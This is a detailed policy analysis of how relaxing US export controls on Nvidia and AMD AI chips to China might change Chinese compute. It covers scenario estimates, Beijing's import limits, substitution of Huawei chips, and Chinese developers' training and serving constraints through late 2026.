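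| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 million (ChinaTalk) | 0.56–1.1 million | Total to about the end of 2025; count of each maker's chips | About 1.1 million more in 2026, of which Huawei 0.88 million (Epoch AI) |

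## Quantitative estimates: how much compute a relaxation would add

In early 2026 Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, by ChinaTalk's estimate, and Chinese factories were on course to make about 1.1 million more during the year. Newly permitted American chips add to that total only if four things happen. Washington has to license the chips, factories have to supply them, Beijing has to admit them, and Chinese companies have to pay for them and find the electricity to run them. Whichever of these allows the fewest chips sets the limit:

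added compute = smallest of (chips licensed, supplied, admitted, affordable) × performance per chip − compute from the purchases replaced

If Beijing admits only 100,000 chips a year, for example, and Washington already licenses at least that many, doubling the number licensed would add no compute in China. Licensed purchases also partly replace compute that China would get through other routes, so an estimate of the added compute has to subtract the amount replaced.

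The best-known models date from late 2025, when Trump was deciding which chips to let companies sell to China. They deal mainly with what Washington might allow and what Chinese companies would want to buy, and they assume that Beijing would not obstruct the purchases.

### The published models

The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimated how much of the AI compute made in 2026 would go to the United States and to China. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 31 times as much as China. That lead would shrink to less than 4 times if Washington allowed exports of the B30A, the China-only Blackwell chip with half the B300's performance at half its price. In the most aggressive scenario, in which all American chip companies sold comparable products, China would get 1.1 times as much as the United States.

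A second study, the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), examined nine scenarios. It appeared on 7 December, the day before Trump announced the H200 sales. It assumed that China would spend as much on H200s as it would have on B30As but get less for the money, because H200s provide about 70 per cent as much training speed per dollar as B300s. It also assumed up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies and some continued smuggling of Blackwells.

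The estimated effect of unlimited H200 sales depends on whether developers can use Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks. With 8-bit arithmetic, those sales would cut the American lead in computing power from 21 times to between 1.3 and 4.0 times. If American companies made full use of 4-bit arithmetic, the lead would fall from 49 times to between 2.1 and 6.7 times.

The Institute for Progress estimates that Blackwell's advantage over the H200 in answering users' requests is only about 1.7 times per dollar, which helps explain how the older chip could close so much of the gap. Nvidia had advertised Blackwell as 30 times faster, but the institute found that Nvidia was comparing Blackwell at its best with the H200 at its worst. The institute divided the 30 by 2 because companies did not yet use 4-bit arithmetic at scale, by 3.5 because Nvidia had compared a well-connected system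 with a poorly connected one, and by 2.5 because the H200 costs less. The adjustment for connections assumes that Chinese companies could link H200s in larger groups than Nvidia currently supports. For training, a cluster of H200s would cost about 50 per cent more than an equally fast cluster of B300s, and the Chinese government could cover some of the difference.

McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, based its estimate on Nvidia's output instead of Chinese spending. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would export 3 million H200s to China in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 exports would be about 9 per cent of the computing power Nvidia produced that year, which he considered modest because China had provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. He compared the exports with a deliberately generous forecast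 that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even with that forecast, the H200s exported in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Split equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, they would have given each company 750,000 chips, enough for nearly three times the capacity of xAI's Colossus, then the largest data centre operating.

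Nvidia, which wanted the sales, expected similar demand. On its August 2025 earnings call, Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion for that year if Nvidia could offer competitive products. At the later price of $27,000 a chip, that would buy about 1.9 million H200s. The Carnegie Endowment cited an Institute for Progress estimate of more than 2 million chips in a year without restrictions. The two sides therefore disagreed more about whether the sales would do harm than about how many chips China wanted.

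Supporters of relaxation often play down the harm by comparing the H200 with what Americans can buy. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that selling the chip would not "squander" America's main advantage because it belongs to a generation first released in 2022. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, has called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market.

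Both sides can be right, because those 879,868 licensed chips equal about 4 per cent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship worldwide in 2026, but about 80 per cent of what Chinese chipmakers will produce that year.

The leads of 21 to 49 times can also mislead because they cover only one year's new chips and leave out smuggled and rented ones, which make up more than half of the compute that Chinese companies use. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72 per cent of all AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including Chinese-made chips. That ratio of about seven to one probably still understates China's position, because it counts chips by location, so a chip that Tencent rents in Japan counts as Japanese.

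### Why 3 million became 120,000

In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS's licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026, which include AMD's MI325X as well as the H200. Comparing these records with the other published figures shows where the expected sales were lost.

| Measure | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| McGuire's assumed H200 exports for 2026 | 3 million |
| Chips for which companies sought licences | 3.4 million |
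| H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by January 2026 | over 2 million |
| H200s that Nvidia had made and not sold by March 2026 | about 950,000 |
| Chips that BIS licensed | 879,868 |
| H200s that Beijing was reportedly willing to approve | fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s that Nvidia sold to China by 25 October 2026 | about 120,000 at most |

The demand forecasts held up well. Companies applied for more chips than McGuire had assumed, although applicants may ask for more than they expect to get. Washington approved about a quarter of the chips requested, including 150,000 for Tencent alone, which was still far more than the "small amounts" Nvidia described in its August filing. Nvidia had enough H200s in stock to fill the licences, but Beijing's import approvals were the tightest limit.

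The models gave little weight to the possibility that Beijing would refuse the chips. The Institute for Progress knew that Beijing had blocked the H20, but reasoned that Chinese companies would buy H200s in large numbers because China had no competing chip and Beijing had not restricted the H200. McGuire thought that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. If so, the refusals should have ended when Trump offered the H200. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell, but it also reserved inference work for Chinese chips, and it would have had little reason to do that if it only wanted a better offer.

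McGuire asked what would happen if Nvidia exported 3 million chips, and the Institute for Progress modelled sales without a limit on quantity. Both were examining a choice Washington faced, so it would be unfair to treat their figures as failed forecasts. But readers who took the figures as predictions of what the H200 decision would do were wrong by a factor of about 25.

Chinese production also turned out higher than expected. McGuire's middle forecast was 400,000 Huawei chips in 2025 and 1 million in 2026, whereas Epoch AI now estimates 800,000 and 1.5 million. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (Institute for Progress, March 2026) puts a million American chips at about four times what China could make in 2026, adjusted for performance, which implies Chinese output of about 250,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone is 880,000, including chips made with foreign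 memory.

The proportional effect of a relaxation depends on how much new compute China would get without it. A million H200s would have multiplied China's new supply by five if that supply had otherwise been 250,000 H100-equivalents. The increase would have been about 60 per cent if Chinese chipmakers had supplied 1.1 million H100-equivalents and smugglers roughly half a million more, assuming smuggling continued at its 2025 rate.

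### Four scenarios from late 2026

The scenarios below start from early December 2026, when Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s and the remote-access rule had just taken effect. They all assume that one fifth of the new compute replaces compute that Chinese companies would have obtained anyway, mostly from smuggled or rented chips. That fraction is a judgement, and if the true figure were a half, the net gains would be nearly 40 per cent smaller.

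**H200 sales resume at the late-2026 pace.** At $27,000 each, Nvidia's sales in its last reported quarter come to about 89,000 chips, or 356,000 a year. About 760,000 licensed chips have been made but not sold. Power would not be a serious obstacle either. The Institute for Progress lists a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H200s, so 356,000 chips would need about 450 megawatts before cooling, spread over several companies and sites. Beijing would again set the limit. If it keeps to a total of 200,000 approvals, as AsiaOne reported, Chinese companies could buy only about 80,000 more chips, less than three months of sales at the recent pace.

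**Beijing lets in the H200s stored in Hong Kong.** If the report of 600,000 stored chips is right, China could gain 600,000 H100-equivalents within months. The chips would cost about $16 billion and need about 765 megawatts of power before cooling, which mainland China could supply far more easily than Hong Kong. Chinese internet companies recently ordered Nvidia graphics cards with a list price of more than double that amount, so they could probably afford these chips. Nvidia would have to resume sales, but Trump would not have to make a new concession as long as the existing licences cover the chips.

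**Washington allows a Blackwell-class chip.** The B30A's TPP would be about 27,000, or 1.7 times the H200's, but that score is based on 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits the B30A would perform about 2,250 trillion operations a second, only 14 per cent more than the H200, and McGuire notes that the H200 has 20 per cent more memory bandwidth. A Chinese developer who trains with 8-bit numbers would therefore gain little from using the B30A instead of the H200, which Trump has already approved. The effect of allowing the B30A would depend mainly on how many China bought. If Beijing rationed it like the H200, at 200,000 a year, China would gain 230,000 to 340,000 H100-equivalents before replacement. A million chips, at about $20,000 each, would add 1.1 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

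**Washington reopens remote access.** Chinese companies would need no import approval, and other countries' data centres would supply the power. How much compute they gained would depend on how strictly BIS had been applying the new rule. ChinaTalk's central estimate for rented compute is 1.03 million H100-equivalents, so if BIS had been refusing licences for half of it, reopening would restore about 0.5 million. Reopening would have a larger effect on growth. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected rental to provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. The chips inside China could reach about 3.9 million H100-equivalents by then, even without new smuggling. Rented compute would have to equal half that, or about 2 million, to make up a third of the total.

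| Scenario | Tightest limit | H100-equivalents before replacement | After one fifth is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 sales resume for a year | Beijing's approvals | 80,000–356,000 | 64,000–285,000 |
| Hong Kong stock admitted | Size of the stock | 600,000 | 480,000 |
| B30A allowed, Beijing rations it for a year | Beijing's approvals | 230,000–340,000 | 180,000–270,000 |
| B30A allowed, 1 million sold in a year | Washington's licences, by assumption | 1.1–1.7 million | 0.9–1.4 million |
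| Remote access reopened, to the end of 2027 | Data-centre capacity abroad and Chinese budgets | 0.5–2.0 million | 0.4–1.6 million |

Generous licensing of remote access could add more compute than selling a new chip, because Beijing cannot block remote access at customs. The B30A scenarios are the least likely to happen soon, since the defence bill would ban such sales until mid-2028.

The January 2026 rule limits how many more H200s BIS can approve. The Institute for Progress estimated that the rule's 50 per cent cap allows between 787,000 and 1 million H200s. The number of chips already licensed falls within that range, although some are AMD chips, which have a separate cap. BIS would have to change the rule to approve millions of H200s.

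H100-equivalents measure capacity, and a training run gives a better sense of what that capacity can do. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 90 days contain about 7.8 million seconds. If a developer used 100,000 chips, a sixth of the Hong Kong stock, at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the calculation would be:

100,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × (7.8 × 10⁶) × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

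A training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would use about 15 times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in March 2023. According to McGuire, the largest training runs grow by a factor of 4.2 each year. At that rate, they would have reached 3 × 10²⁶ operations in early 2025 and would be more than ten times larger by now. The full stock of chips could support six runs of 3 × 10²⁶ operations at once, or a single run of about 2 × 10²⁷ if one developer could connect all the chips.

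### Do American chips replace Chinese ones?

Nvidia and its allies in the administration argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei of customers. Their critics reply that Beijing will support Huawei whatever Washington does, so every American chip adds to China's total computing power. The more H200s replace Huawei chips, the more they hurt Huawei and the less compute they add, so an H200 adds its full performance only if it takes no sales from Huawei.

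Park, in *The Great Decoupling*, cites Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market will fall from 39 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent in 2026, while Huawei's will reach about 50 per cent. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Huawei made that forecast when H200 shipments had stalled, and based it on existing orders for the 950PR. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, judged that the first H200 deliveries had come too late for Nvidia to regain its position.

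These figures show who benefits when Nvidia is absent, but Washington only partly caused that absence, because Beijing held back chips that Washington had allowed. ITIF argues that the American ban had been "achieving exactly what China wanted", because the Chinese government wants its companies to buy domestic chips even if they are worse. That criticism of the ban is fair, but the same preference also undermines the case for using sales to create dependence, because Beijing can block the sales itself, as it has done.

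The experience of 2024 gives a better test, because China could buy Nvidia's H20 freely that year. Neither Huawei nor Beijing scaled back in response. Nvidia made about a million H20s in 2024, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate that the Institute for Progress cites. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. The H20 was slow for training, so a faster chip might have disrupted Huawei's plans more.

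In 2026, memory supply limited Huawei's output more than demand did. A company that can sell every chip it makes does not cut production when a competitor arrives, though it may have to lower its prices, leaving less money for research. This supports the critics' view that most H200s would have added to China's compute. It is also the reason for assuming a replacement rate as low as one fifth, and for expecting most of the chips replaced to be smuggled or rented.

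Supporters of relaxation have a stronger argument about software. Developers who use Nvidia's chips have little reason to fix the faults in Huawei's programming tools, and a complete ban would push China's best engineers to do that work. The Institute for Progress accepts that this could happen, but replies that Beijing already makes leading developers work with Huawei and that better software will be of little use while Huawei can make so few chips. The second reply will become less convincing over time. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Once Huawei has more chips to sell, American sales will replace more of them, and the quality of its software will matter more.

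Opinion in China is also divided. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate between those who put self-reliance first and a "buy" camp, which wants the most advanced American processors because it believes Chinese AI would otherwise fall behind. Beijing's reported policy of admitting some H200s for training only is a compromise between the two. The policy also weakens the argument that chip sales would keep China dependent on American technology, because Beijing lets Nvidia in where Huawei is weakest and can shut it out again once Huawei improves.

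AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which Washington would allow sales of chips that match the best ones China can already make in large numbers, and would set the quantity according to America's lead in total compute. American companies could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers the benefit of each new American design. Under that standard, the H200 would be too fast until Huawei could make the Ascend 960 in large numbers, probably in 2028.

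### What the sales cost American buyers

Critics also say that making chips for China leaves fewer for customers in the United States. The Institute for Progress found that this depends on whether the chips already exist. Recorded sales of new H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025 as customers moved to Blackwell, so selling old stock to China probably took little from American buyers. The evidence is mixed, though, because the hourly rental price of an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 during 2025. Some American customers might also have bought the stock at the $27,000 offered to China, which was below online prices of $30,000 to $34,000.

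New production is different, because the H200 and the B200 use the same kind of memory stack and suppliers had sold all they could make in 2026. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight, so the memory for 100,000 H200s could have gone into 75,000 B200s. At 8 bits a B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second and an H200 1,979 trillion:

0.75 × 4,500 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 1.7

Each unit of compute that China gains from a newly made H200 would thus leave other buyers with 1.7 fewer units, if memory is the tightest constraint on production and suppliers cannot make more of it. The loss to the United States alone would be smaller. About three quarters of the world's AI compute is there, according to the Institute for Progress, and if American buyers would have received that share of the B200s, they would lose about 1.3 units.

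By the same reasoning, each unit of compute sold to China as H200s would take more from other buyers than a unit sold as B30As, which counts against the view that the H200 is the safer concession. A B30A has half the performance of a B300 and would need about half the silicon and memory, so each unit of compute sold as B30As would leave other buyers with about one unit less. The H200 would leave them with even less because it provides less compute from the same amount of scarce memory. Rented chips also reduce the supply for others, since a B200 that Tencent rents in Japan is unavailable to anyone else.

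Nvidia's decisions in 2026 show that the trade-off was real. It made about 250,000 new H200s for China early in the year, then reportedly stopped in March while it waited for Beijing's approval and moved the capacity to its Rubin chips. At the six-to-eight ratio, the memory in those H200s would have been enough for about 188,000 B200s, or roughly 430,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia had sold China at most 120,000 H200s by late October, and hundreds of thousands of finished chips sat in storage. American buyers may therefore have lost more compute to the H200 policy than Chinese companies gained from it.

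## Reports from Chinese developers: how short of compute they are and what more would change

In the summer of 2026 some Chinese AI developers struggled to serve everyone who wanted to use their models. By November Tencent said that Chinese chips could handle that work, but that it would need longer to train its next model. How much a relaxation would help these companies therefore depends on what they used the new chips for.

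### Rationing and spending

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its model Kimi K3 in mid-July and stopped accepting new subscribers within days. The company wrote that demand had come "close to the limits of our current capacity" (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at 8 bits each would fill the memory of about 20 H200s.

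DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, changed course on prices at about the same time. In May it had started a price war by permanently cutting what it charges software developers for its V4 model by 75 per cent (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). From mid-July it doubled its rates at busy hours, which DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compares to electricity markets. A company with plenty of spare chips would have little reason to push customers towards quieter hours.

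Both episodes are weak evidence about the effect of export controls. American companies also limit use when a new model is popular, and start-ups don't buy enough chips to cover brief peaks in demand. Moonshot also had a reason to publicise the shortage, since selling out makes a product look popular.

Capital spending is a better sign, because companies are committing their own money. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier, and Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), up 60 per cent (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). A tenth of Tencent's spending would have bought about 45,000 H200s at $27,000 each. Tencent had received only about 10,000 by August, so supply evidently limits the largest companies more than money does.

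### Serving users became easier

Tencent told investors in November that the new remote-access rule had not hurt its cloud business, which mostly runs models that are already trained. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said that a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips could now do this work. He added that, over the previous year, Chinese chips had begun to produce far more output than Tencent had thought possible (Zheng, 2026, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*).

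Better model design explains much of the change. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights but uses only about 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, according to Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026). At 8 bits each, 16 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes, which Huawei's Ascend 950DT can read from memory in about 4 milliseconds. An H200 needs almost four times as long to read a conventional model with 70 billion weights. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that, before final refinement, the model performed about as well as the earlier V4-Pro, which uses many more weights per token.

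DeepSeek already serves customers this way. In December it published the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Other developers can reuse that code, so they should get some of the saving too.

Alibaba was less confident than Tencent. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the rule would affect next year's products and services, and that cloud revenue growth could slow from 53 per cent to between 30 and 45 per cent before recovering by 2028. Both companies had good reason to reassure their shareholders, but Wu still gave a warning. The shortage of chips for serving users has therefore probably eased but not ended.

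### Delayed models

The companies expect to lose time in training. Martin Lau warned about the training schedule for the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model. He said Chinese companies now had less access to advanced computing power abroad, whether they rented it or built their own data centres.

Moonshot's forecast is the most specific. Without overseas computing power, the time between its major models would grow from the usual six months to a year or more, according to people who spoke to Reuters for a story in The Business Times. Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027 instead of early 2027. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) also cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing K3, which makes the forecast more plausible.

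But the forecast describes the worst case, because BIS may still license large rentals and small ones need no licence. Moonshot may also have some advanced chips in China. Stan (2026) reports in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* that Bloomberg saw documents showing the company renting 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 inside China, where Washington bars the chip. Moonshot disputes the documents. If each server held the usual eight chips, the 32 servers would equal about 870 H100s, far too few to replace a large cluster abroad.

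Another developer, Z.ai, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but was already late when the rule took effect. One person told Reuters that the delay was partly due to American companies' defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The same person said the new computing restrictions could push the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later. OpenAI and Anthropic have also shut out Moonshot, which has turned to Google and Meta models for distillation, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).

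Both measures came within months of each other, so a delayed Chinese model in 2027 will not by itself show that the chip controls worked. The two measures also reinforce each other. A developer that distils a stronger model benefits from computing that someone else paid for, and without distillation it needs more chips of its own. Relaxing the chip controls would therefore help Chinese developers more now than it would have a year ago.

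### Can Huawei's chips train a leading model?

A new American concession would matter much less if Chinese chips could handle the largest training runs. Developers train a model in two main phases. In pre-training, which usually takes the most compute, the model learns from a very large amount of text. In post-training, developers refine it for tasks such as reasoning and coding.

The Shenzhen government announced in June that a team led by Huawei had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. By peak speed, that cluster equals about 760 H100s. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but still struggling with training.

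DeepSeek now plans a far larger test of Chinese chips. It plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) reports that the chips would be the main hardware for training the company's next model, V5. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on Chinese chips was a major priority and that Huawei could start delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

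On paper the cluster is large enough. If a 950DT runs 16-bit arithmetic at half its 8-bit speed and the developer achieves 40 per cent of the peak, the time for a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations is:

3 × 10²⁶ ÷ (160,000 × 500 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 9.4 million seconds, or about 108 days

A cluster of 100,000 H200s would need about 90 days at the same share of peak speed. The main uncertainty is whether DeepSeek can reach 40 per cent. According to the investor analysis that Huxiu published, the difficulty is communication and fault recovery across 10,000 or more chips, and nobody has yet shown that Chinese chips can support pre-training of a leading model.

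Faults interrupt training more often as clusters grow. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100s in 2024, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a job on 160,000 chips would stop about every 19 minutes. Each time, engineers or software have to find the fault and restart from a saved copy of the model. If each restart took ten minutes, the cluster would lose about half its time.

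Opinions differ on how soon DeepSeek can solve this. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software "already mature" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027. However, they measured the 950PR, a chip Huawei designed for processing prompts, and single-chip measurements reveal little about faults in a huge cluster. The analysis in Huxiu forecasts full results only in 2028 and reports that DeepSeek calls the plan its biggest gamble.

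Alibaba is more positive about its own chips. Wu said they could already support the training of very large models, but production would not increase substantially until 2027 or 2028. Alibaba plans to list its chip division on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so it has a reason to praise its chips. Both companies' timetables suggest that American chips will matter most to Chinese training over the next year or two.

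### Which kind of access would help most

Chinese developers need compute for three kinds of work, and each type of American concession would help with some more than others.

| Work | What it requires | What would ease it most |
|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | Tens of thousands of well-connected chips for months | Large rented clusters of Blackwell chips |
| Serving users | High memory bandwidth, spread over many sites | H200s, if Beijing allowed this use |
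| Running experiments | Many separate jobs, each on a modest number of chips | H200s or rented chips, even in small lots |

Tencent's roughly 10,000 H200s are too few for the largest training runs, since a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations would take them about two and a half years. Rented Blackwell clusters suit these runs best because the chips are faster and come already connected and supported. Developers who train with 8-bit numbers would gain little from being allowed to buy the B30A as well as the H200.

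The H200 would suit inference (running models for users), but Beijing prefers Chinese chips for this work, so new H200 licences would help with it only indirectly. A company that moves inference to Ascend chips can free its older Nvidia chips for other work.

The compute shortage may do its most lasting harm by limiting experiments, which receive the least attention but are how researchers find better methods. Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI devoted a massive amount of compute to research on its next generation, while meeting customers' demand took up most of Alibaba's. The remote-access rule affects experiments least, because many fit under its threshold of about 758 H200s. DeepSeek needed 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 to train its V3 model in 2024. Because the H200 calculates at the same speed, 758 of them could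 repeat the entire run in about five months and finish a small experiment in days.

Reopening remote access would therefore mainly help with the largest training runs, while a steady supply of H200s would help more with a company's everyday research.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The gap depends heavily on the test. In July, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on some benchmarks, including a ranking for front-end web development. In late November, after the new restrictions, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

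DeepSeek's papers help show which part of its gap with leading American models comes from compute. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company reported matching GPT-5 on reasoning benchmarks about four months after OpenAI released it. But DeepSeek's model had less world knowledge than the leading American models, which the company attributed to "fewer total training FLOPs" (less computation in training). The model also needed longer answers to reach the same quality, so the shortage of training compute later raised the cost of serving users. Half a year later, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company again reported matching closed models on many reasoning measures while trailing them on knowledge.

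None of these companies says what share of the gap is due to compute. In the closest published estimate, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in language models in general over the preceding decade came from more compute, and the rest from better algorithms. That split may not apply to Chinese developers, who can copy published algorithms and distil American models.

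A rough calculation suggests that these shortcuts have helped a lot. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4.2 each year, a lag of seven months corresponds to a 2.3-fold difference in compute. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute on its territory as China, which at the same growth rate corresponds to a lag of 16 months, or about a year if the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are counted. Chinese models are therefore closer to American ones than one would expect from the hardware alone, although national totals are only a loose guide to how much compute any one developer uses for training.

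By the same arithmetic, doubling a developer's training compute is worth about six months of growth in the size of training runs. The benefit would be smaller if the developer lacked good data or could not use the extra chips well.

DeepSeek has never concluded that its efficient models mean it doesn't need more chips, though people sometimes take them as proof of that. In the V3.2 paper, DeepSeek said it would close the knowledge gap by "scaling up the pre-training compute", and V4-Pro then had more than twice as many weights as V3.2. Efficiency also makes each additional chip more useful, because the developer gets more out of every operation.

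### Military use

BIS originally justified the controls by citing weapons and surveillance, so the effect on commercial models is only part of the case. Most public evidence of military use comes from procurement records. *Silicon Twist* (2022), by Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 24 contracts from 2020 and identified 97 AI chips that the Chinese military had bought, nearly all of them designed by American companies. Reuters reported in January 2024 that similar purchases continued after the first chip rule. For example, the Harbin Institute of Technology, which does military research, bought six A100s in May 2023 to train a model.

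These quantities are tiny compared with the 879,868 chips that BIS had licensed for China by May 2026. A drone can run target-recognition software on a single small chip. A strong language model also needs little hardware to run once somebody else has trained it. V4.1-Flash would fit on one server with eight H200s, and Kimi K3 on about three such servers. Limits on bulk sales cannot stop a buyer who wants 20 chips, because smugglers move hundreds of thousands. In 2025 Nvidia defended itself by telling Reuters that small quantities of old, second-hand chips raised no security concern.

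Supporters of the controls reply that the military depends on the commercial companies' models. Reuters found about a dozen military tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so any military unit with a few servers can run a model that took a vast cluster to train. On this view, limits on bulk sales do affect weapons, because they delay the best model the military can get. This argument is good for planning, intelligence analysis and cyberattacks, where a better general model is likely to help, but weaker for missile guidance. It is also somewhat weaker because the military can use American models with open weights. Researchers linked to the military had already adapted Meta's Llama by 2024.

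The records also leave out secret purchases and chips that the military uses through universities, contractors or cloud services, so 97 is a minimum. BIS also named some uses that do need many chips, such as simulating nuclear weapons. These simulations usually rely on 64-bit arithmetic, and a chip can have a high TPP without being fast at it. The H200, which Trump has approved, is much better for this purpose than the B300, which he withholds. Nvidia lists the H200 at up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, whereas the B300 performs about 1.3 trillion.

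Even so, the number of chips involved is modest. China's Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer, built with Chinese processors in 2016, has a peak speed of 125,000 trillion such operations a second. About 1,900 H200s would match it. A weapons laboratory could get that many from a small part of the smuggling trade, or do without them, but a company training a leading model could not meet its needs from so small a share of that trade or do without the chips.
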